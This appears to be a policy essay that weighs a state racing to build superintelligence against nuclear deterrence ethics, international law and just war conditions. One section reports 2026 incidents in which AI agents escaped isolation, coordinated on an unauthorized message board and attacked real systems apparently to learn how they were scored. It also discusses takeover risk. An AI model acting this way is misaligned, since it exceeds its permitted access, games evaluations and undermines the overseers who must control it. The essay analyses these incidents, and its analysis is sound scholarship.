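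Walzer agrees that the Norwegians had good reason to fear Hitler, but thinks it was for them to decide whether to fight. Britain could have overridden their rights only in a real supreme emergency, and in April 1940 it still had great confidence in its navy and was hoping for a quick victory. The rights Britain's just cause gave it against Germany didn't reduce those of the Norwegians.

Walzer's theory allows a state to endanger neutrals in an extreme case because he counts the survival and freedom of political communities among the highest values. A weapon or technology that might destroy all other communities threatens those same values, which makes the exemption much harder to claim.

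### The Catholic bishops' conditional permission

In 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States issued a letter called *The Challenge of Peace*. They held that deterrence must never include an intention to kill innocent people, but they gave it what Bass quotes as "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance". There were three main conditions:

- Deterrence could serve only to stop others from using nuclear weapons, which ruled out plans to fight and win a long nuclear war.
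- A state could keep enough weapons to deter an attack, but it could not seek superiority.
- Deterrence had to be a step towards progressive disarmament.

An American defence plan from the year before had called for prevailing in a long nuclear war. States came closer to meeting the disarmament condition for a time, as the world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in the 2020s. But no nuclear power has planned to give up all its weapons, and Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026.

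Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons in November 2017, partly because of the danger of accidental detonation, and called it immoral in 2019. Some Catholics think the Church should never have compromised. New Oxford Review's *Moving Beyond Nuclear Pro-Choice* argues that it can never be prudent to choose something that a rule without exceptions forbids.

The bishops meant their permission to be temporary, but they set no deadline and gave nobody the job of ending it if states failed to meet the conditions. No pope condemned possession outright until 34 years later, and the nuclear states kept their weapons anyway. A temporary permission to risk misalignment would have the same weakness unless it expired on a fixed date and someone other than the state taking the risk decided whether to renew it.

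### The 2017 ban treaty and the claim that deterrence keeps the peace

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans making, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries without nuclear weapons voted to adopt it, and it took effect in January 2021. Akira Kawasaki's Japanese-language newsletter (2026) counted 75 full members in September 2026 and another 25 countries that had signed but not ratified. Democracy Now! put the combined total at 101 by December. None of the nine nuclear states has joined, and neither have the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American protection.

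The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and declared that nuclear weapons threaten the security of every state. They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

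The treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the World Court has not ruled it unlawful to use nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake. But the treaty makes it hard for the nuclear states to claim that outsiders silently accept the risk. They also can't dismiss the objectors as a small minority of countries, although nearly half of the world's people live in the nine nuclear states.

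The United States, Britain and France announced in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, arguing that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. New Paradigms Forum's *Russia, China, and the Challenges of Asymmetry in Nuclear Ethics* calls deterring war a moral imperative. If deterrence has prevented a third world war, other countries have benefited too, since the first two spread far beyond the countries that began them.

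The absence of all-out nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 is weaker evidence about the risk than it seems. If the chance of such a war has been the same every year, 77 years without one is good evidence that the chance is below about 4% a year, but not enough to determine whether it is 1% or 0.01%.

Suppose that once every 50 years, deterrence prevents a war like the Second World War, which killed about 70 million people. That would save an average of 1.4 million lives a year. If an all-out nuclear war would kill five billion, deterrence saves lives overall only if the chance of such a war is below about 1 in 3,600 a year. This comparison leaves out freedom and future generations, but it shows that several decades of peace don't prove that deterrence is worth the risk, even for the people it protects.

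Rendall adds that the defenders' argument supports the kind of minimal deterrence McMahan suggested. If fear of losing a few cities is enough to deter a government, about 200 warheads each should serve Russia and the United States as well as thousands do.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Deterrence works by threatening harm. Misalignment, by contrast, is a side effect that a state racing to build AI does not want and would gladly avoid. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, treats these cases differently. It permits an act that has both a good and a bad effect if:

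- the act is permissible in itself;
- the person doing it intends only the good effect;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one; and
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one, which is the requirement of proportionality.

Bombing an arms factory may be permissible even if some bombs will hit nearby houses, but bombing the houses to frighten the government isn't, even if it kills the same number of people. One test for telling the cases apart is whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't occur.

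Ramsey tried to use the doctrine of double effect to defend deterrence. He proposed aiming only at military targets and letting the prospect of unavoidable civilian deaths frighten the enemy. Walzer objected that this plan relied on deaths Ramsey said were unintended. If missiles could destroy bases without hurting civilians, much of the deterrent would disappear. Walzer's objection does not apply to a state racing to build AI, because the state would welcome a system that had no chance of escaping control. The objection would apply if the state used the danger as leverage, for example by threatening to build recklessly unless its rival gave way.

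So objections to murderous intentions and hostage-taking mostly don't apply to the AI race. The objection to endangering outsiders does, and under the doctrine of double effect its force depends on whether the risk is proportionate. Walzer's criticism of Ramsey shows how that test can become too permissive. Ramsey weighed the deaths from an actual strike against the value of the target, but weighed the threat of those deaths against the value of world peace. Almost any number of threatened deaths looks proportionate when compared with world peace. A government could make the same mistake by weighing misalignment risk against the freedom of the whole world, instead of against how much racing reduces the danger to that freedom.

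Walzer also thinks the traditional doctrine is too lenient. He argues that soldiers must not only not want to kill civilians but also try to reduce the harm, even if this requires some sacrifice. He praises Free French pilots who took greater risks by flying low over targets in occupied France so that their bombs would kill fewer civilians. A state developing AI would often have to sacrifice time instead. A government that skipped a six-month safety test to protect its lead could truthfully say that it didn't want a catastrophe, but it would not have met Walzer's requirement.

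## International law: the Nuclear Tests cases and the 1996 advisory opinion

Opponents of nuclear weapons also argued that international law already prohibited a state from endangering others for its own security. They took this argument to American courts and to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. The judges mostly avoided ruling on it.

### Freedom of the seas or reasonableness

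In 1955, a year after the Castle Bravo test, the *Yale Law Journal* published two opposing articles on whether the American hydrogen bomb tests were lawful. Emanuel Margolis argued that they were not, and Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei defended them as lawful security measures. *The Hydrogen Bomb Tests and the International Law of the Sea* (McDougal, 1955) restated the dispute in another journal.

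Margolis asked whether any rule permitted the interference. Ships of all countries may sail and fish on the high seas, and a state may restrict them only if custom or a treaty gives it the power to do so. The United States had declared a warning area of 400,000 square miles, larger than France and Germany combined, and Margolis found no custom or treaty that allowed this.

McDougal asked whether the interference was reasonable, considering everyone's interests. In his view, states made claims on the oceans for fishing, customs patrols or naval exercises, and other states tolerated the reasonable ones, so the law of the sea had never been a fixed set of rules. He thought the nuclear tests were reasonable because they prepared for self-defence, no effective arms control was available as an alternative, and they had hardly disturbed shipping or fishing.

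That list leaves out fallout, although the radio operator of the *Lucky Dragon* had died only the year before. McDougal also relied on reciprocity, since the officials who judge another country's claim will later make claims of their own. This works for naval exercises, which many countries hold, but very few could expect to test a hydrogen bomb, and the same is true of competing in the AI race. Even so, McDougal's legal test limits what a state may do for its security. He defended the American tests as "temporary and limited" interference, a description that does not fit a risk of human extinction.

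### Pauling's lawsuits

In 1958 Linus Pauling and others sued the US Secretary of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission to stop nuclear tests. Marshall Islanders were among the plaintiffs in a second suit. In *Pauling v. McElroy*, Judge Keech (1958) dismissed both suits, finding that the Americans had not shown an imminent threat to any legal interest of their own and that the US Constitution did not protect foreigners living abroad. The Marshall Islanders relied on the United Nations Charter, the trusteeship agreement and the freedom of the seas, but Keech held that individuals could not enforce these in an American court and that only governments could complain of violations, through diplomacy.

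The Marshall Islanders had no government of their own to do that, because the United States governed them. They had already complained to the United Nations Trusteeship Council, which rejected their complaint in 1956.

Pauling's side lost again on appeal in *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960). The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described the plaintiffs as "protestants, on behalf of all mankind", and held that a danger they shared with people generally did not give them standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case, such as a family has when a factory poisons its well. Under this rule, nobody can sue a government for endangering everyone equally.

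Pauling sued again, with more than 250 plaintiffs from 27 countries. This time they proposed, as an alternative, an order against American tests that would take effect only if the Soviet Supreme Court issued a similar one. This sensibly answered the objection that stopping alone would help the rival, but no independent court had power over both governments. Burger (1963), in *Linus C. Pauling v. Robert S. McNamara*, held that decisions about national defence were "reviewable only by the electorate". Unelected judges have good reasons not to run defence policy, but more than 100 of the plaintiffs were foreigners who could not vote in American elections.

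### Australia and New Zealand against France

A government can bring the kind of complaint that Keech said individuals could not. France had tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia since 1966, and on 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each asked the World Court to stop it. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) lists the rights that Australia claimed:

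- a right, shared with all states, to be free from atmospheric tests by any country;
- a right to keep radioactive fallout off its territory unless it consented; and
- a right to use the high seas without interference or radioactive pollution.

The second right included what Australia called its "decisional sovereignty", meaning that Australia alone could decide whether to expose its people to artificial radiation. On this view, France wronged Australia by making the decision for it, even if the dose was harmless. Other states could make a similar argument about misalignment risk.

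France refused to take part in the case. It had accepted the Court's authority except in disputes connected with national defence. In letters to Australia, it pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisers had found no danger to health. It argued that tests which had caused no proven damage broke no law, and asked which rule set the limit on fallout that Australia accused it of crossing. Judge Ignacio-Pinto added that France, like Australia, was sovereign over its territory, and doubted that Australia's wishes alone could take away France's right to test there.

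If any unwanted particle from abroad violated a state's rights, each state could forbid its neighbours from using chimneys, and the result would be what Hansson calls a society of stalemates. Australia answered this objection by distinguishing matter that crosses a border because of a normal and natural use of land from matter that crosses for other reasons. Testing a hydrogen bomb is clearly not a normal use of land. Building a system that might escape human control probably isn't either, though running a data centre is.

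On 22 June 1973 the International Court of Justice ordered France, by 8 votes to 6, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia until the Court had decided the case. The Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France) (Interim Protection)* (1973) records the same vote on New Zealand's request. For these temporary orders, it was enough that the evidence did not exclude irreparable damage, and the judges did not require proof of harm. France carried out two more series of atmospheric tests anyway.

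In 1974 the French president and ministers announced that France's atmospheric nuclear tests that year would be its last. The International Court of Justice held in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) that a public promise can legally bind a state if the state intends it to, even if no other state has accepted it or given anything in return. France was therefore obliged to stop testing in the atmosphere. The Court concluded, by 9 votes to 6, that Australia had what it wanted and there was nothing left to decide.

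Australia had told the Court that it did not regard the first of these statements as a firm undertaking. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974) objected that Australia had mainly asked the Court to declare the tests illegal. Such a declaration would have covered the 12 tests France had carried out since Australia sued, and could have supported a later claim for compensation. Australia could not sue again, because France had withdrawn from the treaty on which the case relied. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its own case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

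France kept its promise, so the lawsuits may have helped to end atmospheric testing in the Pacific. The cases did not settle whether a state may expose another country's people to a small risk without its consent. The ruling on promises could still be useful for AI. If a government publicly committed to a limit on misalignment risk and intended the commitment to be binding, it would have a legal duty to respect that limit even without a treaty.

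### The 1996 advisory opinion

In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court may give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned, but the opinion does not bind them. The United States argued that the question was too vague and abstract to answer.

Some states argued that they were free to use nuclear weapons unless a rule prohibited it. The International Court of Justice (1996) partly agreed, finding that a weapon is unlawful only if a rule prohibits it. No treaty at the time banned nuclear weapons everywhere. But the nuclear states that took part in the case accepted, or did not dispute, that the laws of war limited how they could use these weapons. Without a treaty against superintelligence, a legal objection to racing to build it must likewise rely on general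 duties.

In its main conclusion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the Court found that threatening or using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the laws of war. It also said that it "cannot conclude definitively" whether doing so would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split 7 to 7 on this two-part conclusion, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it.

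The seven judges who voted against it had different reasons. Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma thought the conclusion was too permissive, so together with the seven who voted in favor, ten of the fourteen judges accepted that nuclear weapons were at least generally unlawful. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, objected that the Court had not decided the most important question. He thought some uses could be lawful, and cited evidence that an implied American nuclear threat had deterred Iraq from using chemical weapons in 1991. Rosalyn Higgins also criticized the Court for not deciding. Gilbert Guillaume wanted it to recognize more clearly that states could rely on deterrence to protect their vital interests, and Shigeru Oda thought it should have refused the request.

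The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* points out that if nuclear weapons can be lawful at all, the rules of self-defence suggest that they are lawful only when a state's survival is at stake. The Court did not decide whether they are lawful in that case, which was the only one that really mattered.

The Court also left open whether the survival of one state could outweigh the survival of all. It recognized that nuclear weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", but it declined to estimate the risk that a nuclear exchange would escalate or to decide whether any nuclear weapon was precise enough to limit that risk. The survival clause therefore covers both a small weapon used against a warship in mid-ocean, which might save a country and kill only sailors, and an attack on a rival's cities, which might start a war that starves billions.

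Two judges did address the second case. Bedjaoui wrote in a separate declaration that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above humanity's. Shahabuddeen reasoned that a state's rights exist only within a community of states, so they can't include a right to destroy that community. His argument is good against a state that would knowingly end humanity, but less decisive against one that takes a 2% risk of doing so. Neither judge said how large a risk would be too large.

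### The no-harm rule

The no-harm rule requires a state to take due care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. An early case concerned a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. A tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state's territory. The 1996 opinion confirmed that international law includes a general duty to respect the environment of other states, and described the environment as the living space of human beings, "including generations unborn".

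The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the steps in its 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, so a state can't escape them by arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely. Before it authorizes a risky activity, the state should:

1. Assess the harm that the activity might cause in other countries.
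2. Notify the countries likely to be affected, share the assessment, and wait up to six months for their response.
3. Consult them, if they ask, about ways to prevent or reduce the risk.
4. Take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimize the risk.

If the consultations fail, the state may still go ahead, but it must take the other countries' interests into account. The articles therefore give those countries a right to be informed and consulted, but not a veto. A state may withhold information vital to its national security, but it must still share as much as it can. For an AI project, that would probably include the state's own estimate of the risk.

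The rule also helps answer France's argument that there is no violation without proven damage. In 2015 the World Court found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside a river on the border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A state that raced to superintelligence without assessing the risk to others could similarly break the law even if nothing went wrong.

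The rule is hard to apply to AI. The Court treats some of the duties in the 2001 articles as binding custom, but the articles are not a treaty. They also cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. An AI system that escaped through computer networks and then disabled power grids would cause physical harm, but lawyers could dispute whether its escape was the kind of physical link the articles require.

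In July 2025 the Court strengthened the rule in an advisory opinion on climate change. It held unanimously that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm protects the whole climate system, not just a neighbour's territory. Because the danger is serious, states must meet a strict standard of care, which includes regulating private companies. A state can't excuse itself by pointing out that many others contribute to the harm. States owe these duties to the international community, so a country may complain of a breach even if it has not suffered special damage. Pauling lost in the American courts because everyone shared the danger, and the climate opinion removes much of that obstacle for governments.

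But the opinion is about greenhouse gases, and the judges could rely on decades of scientific reports that governments had approved. Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) try to deal with that uncertainty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI's extinction risk, starting from the claim that nobody knows how large the risk is but most experts accept it is above zero. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious and irreversible harm. They consider precaution a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty. They combine this principle with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

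Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate the content of the precautionary principle. Its legal status is also disputed. The World Court has not declared it a binding rule in itself, and in its climate opinion the Court used precaution to interpret other duties. That may be enough for the argument, since the right to life and the no-harm rule are binding and precaution could help determine what they require. But precaution doesn't specify how much a state must do, so a government that required safety tests and kept racing could say it had taken precautions.

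A supporter of racing can also appeal to precaution. Permanent domination by a rival would be serious and irreversible too, and its probability is just as uncertain. The principle doesn't settle which danger matters more, but it requires a state to treat the two consistently, so the state can't dismiss misalignment as speculative while treating a rival's future dominance as a fact.

It is disputed whether a state's duty to protect the right to life extends to people abroad. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires each member to secure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long maintained that this excludes people abroad, and China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United Nations committee that monitors the treaty holds that a state must respect the lives of people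 abroad if its activities affect them in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against other European countries over climate change because those countries did not have jurisdiction over the claimants.

A duty owed only to citizens would still give outsiders some protection, because a state can't reduce its own people's risk of extinction without reducing everyone else's. But the scope of the duty affects how the state may weigh that risk. If the American government owes the duty only to Americans, it may set the risk to their lives against the protection that racing gives them, without considering whether the same trade-off makes sense for a Kenyan.

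### Self-defence and necessity

A state could accept all these duties and still claim that self-defence overrides them. The Court gave this claim some support in its 1996 opinion, holding that environmental treaties were not meant to deprive a state of its right to defend itself. It added that a state must still consider environmental damage when deciding whether its response is necessary and proportionate.

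But the United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and building an AI model is not an armed attack, whichever side does it. McDougal was careful to describe the hydrogen bomb tests as preparation for self-defence. States may prepare for war, but in peacetime their preparations must comply with their ordinary duties to other countries, including the no-harm rule. Whether a state may lawfully use force against a rival's AI project is a separate question.

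International law also recognizes a plea of necessity, which doesn't require an attack. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for this plea in another set of articles in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the breached duty is owed or of the international community as a whole. These conditions resemble those of Walzer's supreme emergency, except that they also protect other states and the wider community. The World Court has held that the state making the plea is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions.

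A state racing to build AI would have trouble with every condition. Rival dominance is a grave danger, but probably not an imminent one while the rival is behind, and racing is not the only way to avert it if a joint slowdown is possible. Racing also puts human survival at risk, which is surely an essential interest of the international community. The state could reply that a small risk to an interest does not seriously impair it, and no court has ruled on whether it does.

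The outsiders would also need a way to bring the case. The World Court can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. An advisory opinion needs only a request from the General Assembly, where neither country has a veto. In 1994 the Assembly asked whether nuclear weapons were ever permitted, and the judges could not agree on the extreme case. In 2023 it asked what duties states have to protect the climate, which the judges could answer without deciding whether burning fossil fuels is ever permitted. The Assembly could similarly ask what duties a state has before it builds superintelligence, and might get a clearer answer than it did on nuclear weapons.

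## The American case for staying ahead in AI, tested by just war conditions

No court has ruled on whether a state may race to build superintelligence, so the American case for staying ahead depends on the strength of its argument. Its supporters say that a grave danger from abroad justifies putting other people at risk. The just war conditions are the traditional test for such claims, though the supporters are not proposing a war.

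### Why Anthropic and Washington want a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and there are limits to what those people will do. AI could replace them. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and track ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and Anthropic expects better systems to make this repression cheaper, more thorough and easier to export.

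AI would also change the military balance. A government that controls a leading model could deploy a new ability, such as coordinating drone swarms, within weeks. Anthropic gives the example of its own Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find and combine software flaws without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

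A less obvious argument for an American lead is that it would make AI development safer. If Chinese companies are close behind, American companies have a reason to skip tests, and the American government has a reason not to regulate them. In a 2025 interview with the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei worried that if the two countries stayed roughly even, basically nothing would hold either of them back. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, it would have to enforce its chip export limits and stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation.

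In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls a lead in AI a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. He most wants to avoid a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He isn't sure nuclear weapons would deter the stronger side, which might use AI to find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. And because each generation of AI can help design the next, whoever is ahead might become impossible to catch.

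The American government puts the case more simply. The Trump administration made global dominance in AI an official goal in July 2025. The following May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Feith (2026), testifying to a Senate committee in June, praised the administration for recognizing that America must win the race. In September, President Trump explained his wish to stay ahead by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*).

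Both Anthropic and the government would gain if everyone accepted this argument. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Amodei says AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. The government would gain economic growth, military power and leverage in trade talks. These interests are a reason to check the premises carefully, but they don't show the premises are false. Anthropic has also turned away customers because of its position. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told senators that it refuses to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based.

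### The 2026 incidents and the estimates of extinction risk

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills but had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

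The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He adds that other companies, including his own, have had similar but less severe incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions another incident, in which an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system.

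These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can pursue aims nobody gave them and attack real targets in the process, and that leading companies don't reliably prevent this. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction, because none of them shows that an AI system could resist humans for long or would have a reason to kill them.

Estimates of that larger danger vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, though he considers the current risks low (Maxwell 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *An International Agreement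 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Averaging these figures makes little sense because they cover different disasters and periods.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to all such percentages because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. A figure from a senior researcher therefore suggests expertise that doesn't exist. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) is also unsure how worried to be, but says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because the stakes are so high. Cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight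 million lives in expectation.

Gold is right that the figures rest on judgement, informed by trends and by experiments on weaker systems. But nobody has observed a state dominating the world through AI either, so an advocate of racing who rejects Hubinger's 10% for lack of a track record must also reject predictions of a Chinese world dictatorship.

Amodei makes a different objection in his November essay, that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it shouldn't be treated as fixed. If he is right, a state needs to know how much risk racing adds compared with going more slowly, which it can't learn from a single risk figure for AI as a whole.

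### Just cause

A Chinese lead in AI would not be an attack. Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of real wrongs, such as hacking companies and governments around the world, but a state can answer those with better cyber defences or sanctions. The supposed justification for racing, which is much riskier, is a prediction that a rival will become dominant.

Walzer allowed a state to strike first when its rival clearly intends to harm it, is actively preparing to do so, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits. There is some evidence of preparation, since the Chinese military is buying AI to coordinate unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. The evidence that China intends to dominate the United States, let alone the world, is much weaker. People in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, have a stronger case for fearing China than Americans or Brazilians do.

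An advocate could reply that this standard is too strict, because building AI is less drastic than striking first. States often buy tanks out of fear, and nobody expects them to prove that an attack is coming. But tanks in Ohio don't endanger Brazilians, whereas an AI system that might escape human control does. A precaution should require stronger evidence when it puts bystanders at greater risk.

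Critics say the evidence is missing. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* cites Amodei's concession that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries should care about whether it is aggressive abroad. The distinction is useful, but repression at home and aggression abroad are connected. A government that sells surveillance systems to other autocrats harms people outside its borders, and one that its people can't remove has fewer restraints on starting a war.

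Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that leading in AI does not necessarily mean dominating the world. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals, energy and trained units needed to win a drone war. It might also lose its lead when the next model comes out. He also finds Amodei inconsistent for warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey its government.

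If that last criticism is right and AI is hard to control, a Chinese dictatorship is less likely to dominate the world with it but more likely to lose control of it, which would be no better for Brazilians. As for factories, Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up research and manufacturing, so that a lead in models becomes a lead in everything else. Nobody knows whether that would happen quickly enough to matter.

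Anthropic's account of what happens if the United States fails to act is milder than a world dictatorship. In that scenario, Chinese models in 2028 are only a few months behind American ones. China hacks more effectively, the military balance shifts in its favour, and its cheap AI spreads through poorer countries. This would harm American security and American companies, but Kenya's government might welcome a second supplier, even if it worried about depending on Beijing. The cause therefore looks like a serious fear with some evidence behind it, and it is strongest for the people closest to Chinese power.

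### Last resort

Racing is a last resort only if nothing less dangerous would work well enough to prevent a rival from becoming dominant. By December 2026 a state had at least four other options, most of which it could combine.

| Option | Slows American AI | Slows Chinese AI | Needs China's agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing within the American lead | Yes | No | No | The lead may be only about six months |
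| Export controls on chips | No | Yes | No | They lose their effect within years and anger China |
| US–China incident hotline | No | No | Yes | It leaves the speed of development unchanged |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | It gives up the American lead and lacks political support |

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed it in September, saying that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Bauschard reports that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the amount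 of their lead over China.

The American lead doesn't allow much time for safety work. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind. *An International Agreement* estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Six months is a quarter to a half of that, and the United States would have to gain the rest by slowing China down or making an agreement with it.

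Export controls slow China down without speeding up American AI. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker NVIDIA in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Smugglers evade the controls, though, and American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Amodei expects the controls to work for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own advanced chips. During those years, however, the controls weaken the case for racing, because a country with such a large advantage in computing power has more room to slow down than one whose rival is about to overtake it.

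The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei's September essay called for an AI slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The *Global Times*, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Bessent, by contrast, believed that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Both could be right, since a rival that negotiates because it is behind might stop if the leading country tried to make its lead permanent.

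The two governments have taken small steps. In May they discussed how to keep terrorists and criminals from exploiting the most powerful models, which is a problem of misuse, not misalignment. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped system for an attack by the other, but it wouldn't make either side slow down.

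*An International Agreement* proposes much more, with the United States and China leading a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training AI models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is below what several leading models already used in 2025, and would monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup>. Inspectors would supervise any site with more than 16 advanced chips. The coalition would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year.

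The proposal acknowledges that it would give up the American lead, delay useful technology and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. It argues for accepting these drawbacks because superintelligence could also concentrate power, since a handful of people in a private company might end up controlling it. This is a reasonable reply to someone who mainly fears tyranny, but it is less reassuring about who would be in charge, because the governing council would begin with only the United States and China.

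The last resort condition doesn't require a state to try hopeless options, and Amodei wrote in January that slowing AI down substantially was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was calling for a slowdown. In December he said that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major powers joined, though he doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). Since a leading advocate of staying ahead changed his mind this much in a year, governments should be slow to conclude that there is no alternative.

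Neither government has tried very hard to negotiate a slowdown. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering", and Trump brushed them aside the same week. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think China's position may change if its companies find signs of danger in their own models. They also warn that methods for verifying compliance are still immature. That makes a treaty difficult, but either government could still offer to slow down if the other does. Until the United States has made a serious offer, it can't say that China's refusal forced it to race. A policy of export controls and pacing comes much closer to meeting this condition than an all-out race does.

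### Authority, intention and chance of success

The United States has an elected government that may take risks on behalf of Americans. But it hasn't decided how much misalignment risk to accept, and Congress has set no limit, so in practice each company decides for itself how much is acceptable. Amodei includes AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power, and notes that they lack the legitimacy of a state. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, put evaluators inside companies and limit how far AI may speed up its own development. Voluntary restraint can't replace such a law because, as Leicht points out, almost as much risk remains if one major developer refuses to slow down. But even with a perfect law, the US government could accept risk only on behalf of Americans.

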